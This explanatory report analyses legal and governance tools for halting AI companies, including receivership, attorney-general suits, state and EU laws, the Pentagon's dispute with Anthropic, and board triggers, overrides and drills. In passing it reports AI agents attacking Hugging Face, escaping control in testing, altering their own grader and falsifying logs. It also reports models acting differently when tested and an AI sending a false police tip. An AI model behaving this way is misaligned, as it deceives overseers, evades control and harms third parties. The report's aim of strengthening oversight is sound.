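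### Someone to run the company afterwards

Regulators are more willing to stop a company if they know what will happen to it. The FDIC could close SVB in a morning because it had the legal power to run the bank, money to protect depositors and staff who had closed hundreds of banks before. Philadelphia Electric stayed in business, and its board could hire experienced managers from the navy and other power companies. Boeing is harder to replace because it and Airbus make most of the world's large airliners. Airlines would have had no adequate alternative for years if it had closed, which is one reason a limit on production was more realistic.

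An AI company's customers could switch to another provider more easily than an airline can replace its aircraft. Taking control of the company would be harder, because a receiver would have to secure the model files, decide which computers to keep running and find people who understood the systems. No public body has done this. The people best qualified to help would be the company's employees, who might refuse, or its competitors, who would gain access to its most valuable secrets.

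The FDIC offered SVB's employees one and a half times their normal salary to stay for 45 days. That was a reasonable offer to bank staff who might otherwise have been unemployed, but it would mean much less to AI researchers with shares worth millions and offers from other laboratories. A receiver taking over an AI company might find that the people who knew how to make its models safe had already left.

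## What outside authorities can do to an AI company now

No American law written for AI gives a regulator the kind of power the NRC used to close Peach Bottom. State attorneys general can investigate an AI company and ask a court to restrain it, as California did with OpenAI in November 2026. The European Commission can make a company take a model off the European market. Congress is considering bills that would let a federal regulator block a release, but has passed none of them.

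### Supervising OpenAI's charity

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the people whom a Delaware nonprofit is supposed to benefit. The Delaware Department of Justice has described OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Either official could take the OpenAI Foundation's directors to court if they abandoned its mission.

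This power applies to OpenAI's models only indirectly. An attorney general cannot withdraw a model, but a court could order the foundation's directors, who control the company, to do their duty. The attorney general would have to show that the directors had neglected the mission, which is harder than showing that a model might be dangerous. No charity controls Anthropic, so nobody can restrain it in this way.

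The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI also gives his office regular information. Members of one of the foundation's committees must be available to meet his staff twice a year, and senior people from the company every quarter. The foundation must give him 21 days' written notice before it agrees to any of these changes:

- a change of control of the company
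- a change to the company's mission
- a charter amendment that weakens the foundation's special shares
- a move of either headquarters out of California

An incomplete notice does not count. The attorney general can hire experts at the foundation's expense to review the proposal. He cannot veto it, but he has three weeks to sue. Disputes about the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

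The 21-day rule does not cover releases or training runs. It protects the foundation's power over the company but does not require the foundation to use it. To challenge a safety committee that never halted anything, the attorney general would have to argue that its members had failed in their duties as directors of a charity.

### Revoking a charter

Delaware's attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke a corporation's charter for abusing or misusing its powers, under section 284 of the state's corporation law. The section applies to businesses as well as nonprofits, so it covers OpenAI and Anthropic. If the court agreed, the corporation would lose its legal existence and a receiver could wind up its affairs.

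Revoking a company's charter is a poor tool for a safety emergency. Delaware courts have generally looked for a sustained course of fraud or lawbreaking, and a dangerous test result is neither. Like voluntary dissolution, revocation also leaves open what happens to the trained models, which a receiver would have to decide.

Delaware has not tried to revoke the charter of a leading AI company. Jennings's spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that even lesser interventions over a corporate charter do "not happen often" and usually concern nonprofit hospitals. A company can also reincorporate in another state, as SpaceX did in Texas. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Pushed to Stay in Delaware* (2026) reported that some shareholder groups urged the two AI companies to stay, mainly because Delaware protects stockholders' access to the courts.

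### The attorneys general after the Hugging Face attack

On 3 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI said its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to Sam Altman. They told OpenAI to preserve its records and protect whistleblowers. They also asked it to "immediately cease and desist" from internal tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking, until it had shown it could run them safely. The letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), asked for a halt to work inside the company, not just to a release.

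OpenAI does not seem to have fully complied. Later that month it tested how well Astra could exploit software flaws, and the results confirmed the model's critical rating. The letter was only a request, and the attorneys general would have needed a court order to force OpenAI to comply.

Outside authorities can demand information. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI on 24 August. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California opened an investigation in September and then served its own subpoena. Duball also mentioned reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI and other developers. California Attorney General Rob Bonta said in September that his office was also looking closely at Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

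On 16 November California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and its commercial company. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses them of knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about it. It alleges that OpenAI removed protections from models during training and testing, and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

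OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that California's suit singled out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Neither side has had to prove its account yet.

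Bonta relies on two broad laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers conduct that interferes with the rights of a whole community, and has traditionally dealt with harms such as pollution. If the judge agrees that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, the court can order the company to change how it tests and trains models. Such an order would go further than the clearest power of OpenAI's safety committee, which is to halt a release.

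The court order matters more than the fines. The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. If the judge counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $200,000. The total could be far larger if the judge counted misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeals court used that method to uphold $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of surgical mesh. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he objects to.

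A trial could be years away. The state can ask for a temporary order before then, but it would need evidence that OpenAI's current testing is dangerous, and OpenAI has changed its safeguards since July. Judges also have little experience supervising AI research. Bonta had at least planned for such cases. He intended to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025).

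### Private lawsuits and Musk v. Altman

A private party that wants a court to stop an AI company needs standing, which usually means showing that the company has harmed that party in particular or is about to. Hugging Face could sue over the break-in. Stockholders can sue over a breach of directors' duties, subject to the limits on such suits. Someone who fears a catastrophe normally can't sue on that basis, because everybody else faces the same risk.

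The rules are also strict for charities. Donors usually cannot enforce a charity's purpose after they give, because that is the attorney general's job. Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI about $44 million, tried to get around this by arguing that its leaders had accepted his money on conditions that they later broke. He sought damages, to be paid to OpenAI's charity, and Altman's removal from the board.

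The federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused in March 2025 to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. She later did not allow the trial to address whether AI might wipe out humanity. On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, and it does not prevent an attorney general from raising that question.

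Musk had also named Bonta as a party, but the attorney general asked the court to dismiss him, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025). Bonta later declined to join the case on Musk's side. Musk, a private plaintiff, spent almost two years in federal court without a ruling on the main issue. Even if he had won everything he asked for, the court would have changed who ran OpenAI but not which models it could build.

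### Laws in California, New York and the European Union

California's AI safety law, SB 53, was the first American statute aimed at frontier developers. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models and has stricter rules for those that could cause large-scale harm.

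| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | EU: AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 |
| Main duties of the largest developers | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | Test models, reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents |
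| Can the authority order a model off the market? | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a fine if a company breaks a promise in its framework, such as a promise to stop training a model that reaches a certain level of danger. But the company writes the framework and can leave that promise out, as OpenAI did in the version it published to comply with the law.

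The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53 in February 2026. It said OpenAI had skipped safeguards that the company's own framework required when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "high" cybersecurity rating. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Ambiguous wording makes a framework considerably harder to enforce, because the company can interpret its own rules after a release. Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026) that Bonta's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

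The fines are also small. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A fine under SB 53 would hardly affect its finances, but a finding that it had broken its safety promises might affect its customers, its share price and any lawsuit against its directors.

New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill that would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. The amendments removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. They also created an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

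The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the danger. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A company that refuses faces the fines in the table. For Anthropic, 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion if all four quarters matched its last one. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so little is known about how it will use them. Its November 2025 proposal to delay the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI did not delay these powers.

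The Commission's power has two large gaps. It covers only the European market, so a company could withdraw a model there and keep selling it in the United States. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A withdrawal order probably could not have applied to the unreleased model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, even though the attack crossed the internet.

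The state laws could also lose their force. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with federal policy. The same month, California Attorney General Bonta and 23 other attorneys general opposed a suggestion that the Federal Communications Commission might override such laws (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025).

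### The White House and Congress

Trump has approved a framework under which AI companies regulate themselves, but his administration has also given them orders. After Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that companies must report security incidents and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*). The force later gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

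It is unclear what law the administration could use against a company that refused, but it also has influence because it buys AI services and controls exports. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) suggest that the administration already runs something close to an approval system for new models. They compare three federal proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

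| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What the government could block | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill from Representative Lori Trahan | Models found to be dangerous | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill from Senator Adam Schiff | The release of any advanced model that lacks approval | Independent organisations, not the government, would do the testing |
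| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | The release of unacceptably dangerous models, and growth in capabilities beyond set limits | Most measures would start after 18 months |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to nuclear plant licensing because it would require a company to get approval before releasing a model. But this requirement would not by itself stop the company from training the model or using it internally.

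The SAFE AI Act deals with that problem more directly. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before staff used them and before the public did. The regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow or what goes into development, such as computing power. It could also require a minimum level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended harm their models did to third parties, which would give victims a clearer right to sue.

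The 18-month delay is a serious weakness, because OpenAI went from the first unauthorised activity to releasing a more capable model in less than four months. But if the bill became law, the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get the power to issue emergency halting orders, which might matter most in the law's first year.

None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. By contrast, a June 2026 draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act that they and others introduced in July still aimed for uniform national rules. Obernolte does not yet support Trahan's revised version, and the SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican backer.

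Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make preventing the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Directors who say they cannot pause because their rivals would continue should want a regulator that can stop every company. They can ask management why the company is lobbying for a weaker law, though it may have good reasons to prefer a modest one that can pass.

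The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### The companies' own standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They first wanted to work with the federal government. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027.

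According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which drew on the same report, the White House had drafted an order for a joint public and private regulator, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed it. The companies' body would support outside testing before a release, set rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors and decide how companies should carry out their voluntary safety promises. Its planners had not agreed whether it should test models itself, and they did not expect to include Meta or most developers of openly available models at first.

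*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this body is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private organisation, but it can fine brokers and expel them from the industry because federal law requires most brokerage firms to join it and a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees its work. The AI companies' body would have neither legally required membership nor oversight by a public agency.

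Common standards could still make a board's decision easier. If all three companies agreed that a certain test result required a pause, a director could propose one without expecting the other two to take advantage of it. However, companies that agree to hold back products may violate competition law, which generally forbids competitors from jointly restricting supply. A safety purpose might help them defend the agreement, but government approval would protect them better.

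### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can also punish a company for restricting how its models are used. In July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The company refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose and argued that a supplier should not decide what the military may do.

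In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic a deadline to accept the Pentagon's demands. He threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defence. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon then designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label intended for suppliers that might expose the military to sabotage. Contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order.

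Anthropic sued in March and told the court that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue that year. Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, suspended the measures challenged in her court, finding that the government had probably retaliated unlawfully against Anthropic for its public statements. But in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation under another law while it considered the case.

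The dispute was about what one customer could do with a model, not about stopping a release or a training run. Anthropic also kept its limits despite the penalty and went on growing. But most companies could not so easily lose a large customer and every contractor that depends on it.

The threat to use the Defense Production Act is more worrying for a board. Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act could force Anthropic to provide its technology on terms it had rejected. If it could, a president might order a company to supply the military with a model that its directors had decided to withhold. Even if every director had approved the release hold and it was consistent with the company's charter, it would not be a defence against a valid federal order.

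## Preparing a stop that will hold

A board can do little about a valid federal order, but it can prepare for resistance from its own managers, staff and partners. OpenAI's directors had prepared very little when they dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, and within five days they agreed to his return. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 describe what a board could arrange before a crisis. It could start by defining what would trigger a stop, because the other arrangements depend on what it expects to stop, and finish by rehearsing the whole plan.

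### Triggers

A trigger is a test result or event that puts a stop into effect. Writing triggers down in advance makes it harder for people who want to launch to explain away a warning.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a board for an imagined project in which the US government takes over the development of artificial general intelligence. Staff would report to the board at regular intervals, each time training compute grew by a set factor, and whenever a model showed an ability on a written list. Some abilities would be tripwires, and if a model reached one, work would halt until effective safeguards were in place. Staff would have to report well before that point. A company's board could, for example, ask for a report when a model first breaks into a poorly defended test network and order a halt when it breaks into a well-defended one.

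Companies' own rules are usually vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 published safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. The scores don't measure what companies do in practice, and Anthropic has since rewritten its framework.

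Fixed triggers go out of date. For example, OpenAI could not fully rely on the ExploitBench test for Astra because the model might have seen some answers in training. A board can give each trigger an expiry date, as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose for the standing instructions that companies give to AI agents. If a trigger expires and nobody renews it, the company should hold new releases, because otherwise management could escape the rule by letting it lapse.

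The evidence may also be unreliable. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, as Gadinis points out. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents altered the program that graded them and falsified their activity logs, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore pause work on more capable models if it became clear that nobody could soon develop reliable tests for them.

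### Someone who can order a stop

In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. People passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) uses the case to show that a working button is not enough when anyone may press it but no one in particular is responsible for doing so.

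Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run by telling one person on duty, who must carry out the instruction. Senior staff would take turns in this role. While on duty they would not interact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever asked for the halt would have to justify it to the project's compliance and risk teams within an hour. If the threat seemed credible, the case would go a few hours later to the board, which would decide whether to extend the pause.

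An employee could abuse this right to sabotage the company's work. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests staff could instead request a pause and get a quick answer, but this might be too slow in an emergency. The one-hour limit already keeps the damage small. If a training run costs $10 million a day, a one-hour false alarm wastes about $400,000.

A release hold needs a director to order it. Delaware law allows a board committee to have a single member, so a board could authorise the chair of its safety committee to hold any release for a week without assembling a quorum. The written authority should also cover models already in use. Perez compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that none provides for halting a model already running.

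### Overrides

Managers who disagree with a stop may go ahead with the release anyway. Sharma would require anyone who overrides a pause to give their name and reasons in writing before the release, so that the chief executive cannot "proceed first and explain later".

Rosenbacke and colleagues want a similar record for every important decision. It would show who supplied the evidence, who objected and why, who decided, whether the company could still reverse the decision, and what happened afterwards. The objector's pay and promotion could not depend on the decision going through. The public would see a summary that names anyone who overrode a warning but protects the person who gave it. Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in companies adopting the idea.

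Hastings-Woodhouse would require more than a simple majority to end a pause that the board itself ordered, but only a simple majority for decisions that are easy to reverse. On a board of seven, a two-thirds rule would require five votes to end a pause, so three directors could keep it in place. A later majority can repeal an ordinary board resolution, so the rule belongs in the charter, which directors normally cannot change without a stockholder vote.

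The larger majority should be required only for votes to proceed. If Anthropic's board also needed five votes to stop, the four directors elected by its trust could no longer order a stop by themselves. Even a well-drafted rule lets a stubborn minority block useful work for months. A board can reduce this risk by requiring the minority to state what evidence would change their minds.

Under Sharma's proposal, bypassing a safeguard would also lead to a prompt report to the responsible board committee, a plan to correct the problem, and a clear penalty. A board could make an unauthorised override grounds for dismissal without severance pay. But Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that people who fear too much personal blame will choose whatever is easiest to defend, like surgeons who keep their death rates low by refusing the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge a decision by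 whether the person disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings, even if it turned out badly.

### Staff and lawyers for the board

Directors who rely on management for information will find it hard to overrule management. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks any software whose failure could endanger astronauts. A safety committee could similarly have a small staff with its own managers and a budget that the chief executive cannot cut.

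Hastings-Woodhouse would divide this work between two teams. One would audit whether staff follow the safety rules and whether the rules work. The other would estimate the chance of a catastrophe before each major step, such as using a new model inside the organisation. Keeping both teams separate from the people who manage the risks makes it harder to adjust an estimate to suit a decision already made.

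The board also needs lawyers whom management did not choose, because a company's general counsel usually reports to the chief executive. These lawyers can prepare resolutions, check the rules for calling a meeting and advise on an inquiry without alerting the person under investigation.

Independent directors may still know too little to use this help. Hastings-Woodhouse wants technical experts on the board but admits that they are scarce. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk. She suggests recruiting from research groups such as METR and Redwood Research. But AI companies already depend on these groups for outside safety evaluations, and a board that hired their best people would weaken those evaluations. It may be more practical to have two or three experts on the board and give the other directors staff who can explain the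 evidence.

### A successor

A board should know who would take over as chief executive tomorrow and whether that person would stay if the staff objected. Preparing a successor is ordinary corporate practice, and OpenAI gave boards another reason to do it in 2023, when its interim chief executive tried to rehire the man she had replaced.

A chief executive who learns of such a plan may think, perhaps rightly, that the directors are plotting against him, and he could sideline the candidate or rally support. The best protection is to make the plan routine. The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have a policy on emergency succession, since any chief executive can fall ill. The independent directors can review the plan every year and tell the chief executive it exists, but keep the candidate's name to themselves.

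They can also ask the candidate in general terms what would make him or her refuse the job. The answer is weaker than a firm promise, but it might reveal that the candidate would never replace this chief executive in a dispute.

### Money and partners

Sharma wants boards to model a 90-day delay as a stress test, not as the right length for every pause. The model should cover staff pay and the forecasts given to investors, as well as cash and bills.

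A board can go further and forbid management from signing any computing contract that would leave too little cash for such a stop. It can also decide that a safety delay will not count against anyone's sales targets. Sharma notes that safety teams otherwise have to argue with people whose targets depend on the launch.

Money will not make a stop hold if a partner continues the work. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, published in the *Harvard Law Review*, suggests that the groups around a private AI company may threaten its mission more than its shareholders do. Microsoft's 2023 offer to hire OpenAI's staff supports this view, and a charter that only weakens investors would not have prevented the offer.

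A board might want a partner to promise not to hire the company's staff after a stop. Such a promise is legally risky. California voids most agreements that keep people from changing jobs, and companies that agree not to hire each other's employees may break competition law. The board could instead limit the partner's licence, for example by barring the partner from using the company's technology to train new models during a safety pause. A partner with Microsoft's bargaining power would probably want something valuable in return.

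Perez warns that stopping an AI agent in one place may leave it running elsewhere. Contracts with cloud companies that sell the model should therefore require them to withdraw it within hours of an order to stop. Sharma advises customers to negotiate for notice when promised protections change, a right to have problems fixed and, where feasible, a way out of the contract. In exchange, the AI company could reserve the right to suspend a model for safety reasons without paying damages.

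### The public explanation

OpenAI's directors explained Altman's dismissal to employees and investors in one sentence about his candour, with no examples. A board can draft most of a better explanation in advance, with separate versions for a release hold, a training pause and a dismissal. Each version would state what the board has stopped, what continues, who is in charge, what happens to employees' pay and shares, and when the directors will decide what to do next.

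The board can't write the reason for the stop until it knows the facts, and it may be unable to publish that reason in full, because a complete account of a dangerous flaw could help someone exploit it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing that a decision was made and its outcome, while an independent supervisor keeps the evidence. A board without such a supervisor could have an outside evaluator publicly confirm that the evidence exists and is serious.

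A leaked draft could cause a crisis, especially if the draft is about dismissing the chief executive. The board's lawyers should keep that draft, and it should not name anyone.

### Conditions for restarting

Perez recounts that on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale, the Commerce Department ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government cited a demonstrated way around the safeguards. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it had to withdraw both models from everyone. It argued that the bypass method was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm.

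Anthropic then trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the method. This fix was specific enough to test, but it dealt only with the method already found, so a board should also ask whether staff have looked for similar ones. Anthropic restored access in stages and made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July. Perez observes that existing rules for stopping AI almost entirely leave out this kind of gradual, conditional return.

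Before training resumes, Hastings-Woodhouse would require a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. She admits that nobody can yet write a complete one for models far more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. A company that applied her standard strictly might never resume training. Its board could set a narrower condition for most pauses, such as an independent finding that staff have corrected the fault, and require a full safety case for models that reach a tripwire.

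Managers can also satisfy published conditions without making anything safer. A company could start counting its build time late, or define the check so narrowly that it finishes early. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who proposed publishing both times, expect this kind of gaming once the numbers matter. They would have an outsider measure both times and define what counts as a complete review before it starts.

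### A rehearsal

Hastings-Woodhouse's model for an emergency drill is CRITIC, which the US government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, the time a message took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. The State Department still holds exercises that aim to deliver a message in under ten minutes.

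An AI company could rehearse a stop once or twice a year:

1. Without warning the staff, the person on duty orders a halt to a small training run and the withdrawal of a test model.
2. An outside observer records how long each takes and whether any copy keeps running.
3. The safety committee's chair calls an emergency meeting and counts how many directors join within two hours.
4. The finance chief reports how long the company could pay its bills.
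5. The board's lawyers produce the resolution and public statement.
6. The directors review what failed and set a date to test it again.

The board cannot openly rehearse dismissing the chief executive, but it can rehearse its response to the chief executive's sudden illness. It cannot learn from a drill whether staff would obey a real order that cost them millions. It will mainly find simpler faults, such as a forgotten copy of the model or a director nobody can reach.

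### A checklist for outsiders

Outsiders need documents to judge these preparations. ProMarket's *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose* (2024) urged AI laboratories to be as open as listed companies about their ownership, executive pay, finances, charters, bylaws and major contracts. Anthropic's listing has made much of this information public, while OpenAI is still a private company.

| Question | Where to look | A good answer |
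|---|---|---|
| What triggers a stop? | Safety framework | A measurable result or event, with a review date |
| Who can order one? | Charter, committee rules, safety framework | A named person whose authority covers training and running models as well as releases |
| Who can override it? | Charter, safety framework | The board, with written reasons beforehand |
| Who advises the directors? | Committee rules, annual report | Staff and lawyers whom management cannot dismiss |
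| Who would replace the chief executive? | Governance guidelines | A policy for emergencies that the board reviews every year |
| Could the company pay for 90 days? | Financial statements | Enough cash after all committed payments |
| Could a partner continue the work? | Major contracts | Limits on the partner's licence during a stop |
| What must happen before a restart? | Safety framework, past announcements | Conditions set in advance and confirmed by an outsider |
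| Has anyone used or tested the stop? | Company reports, court testimony | The date and result of a real stop or an observed drill |

Rosenbacke and colleagues add that each answer should contain a named person, a date, a number that someone else can check, and a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. If nobody has done either, the answer can say so. Publishing the answers carries a risk, because a list of who holds each power also shows whom to pressure.

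OpenAI does only moderately well on the last question in the table. The October 2025 memorandum supplies a date, but it gives the power to halt a release to a committee, not a named person. The committee's chair supplied a number by testifying to two formal requests for a delay, but OpenAI has not identified the models. Nobody has publicly described an order that management opposed or an observed drill. OpenAI could easily improve its answer by publishing a yearly count of delays and holding a drill.

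Anthropic's safety framework specifies who judges a risk assessment and when the board and trust must approve it. But Sharma advises investors to ask how the company would settle a disagreement among these decision-makers.

Investors now have more ways to press for an answer. *Coming Soon*, Lévesque's (2026) summary of her report on AI companies' structures, notes that a listing allows shareholder activism and brings stricter duties under securities law. An Anthropic stockholder could propose that the company publish its override rule and the results of a drill. The founders have enough votes to defeat the proposal, but they would have to do so in public. Investors could also sue if the description of Anthropic's release process in its prospectus turned out to be misleading.
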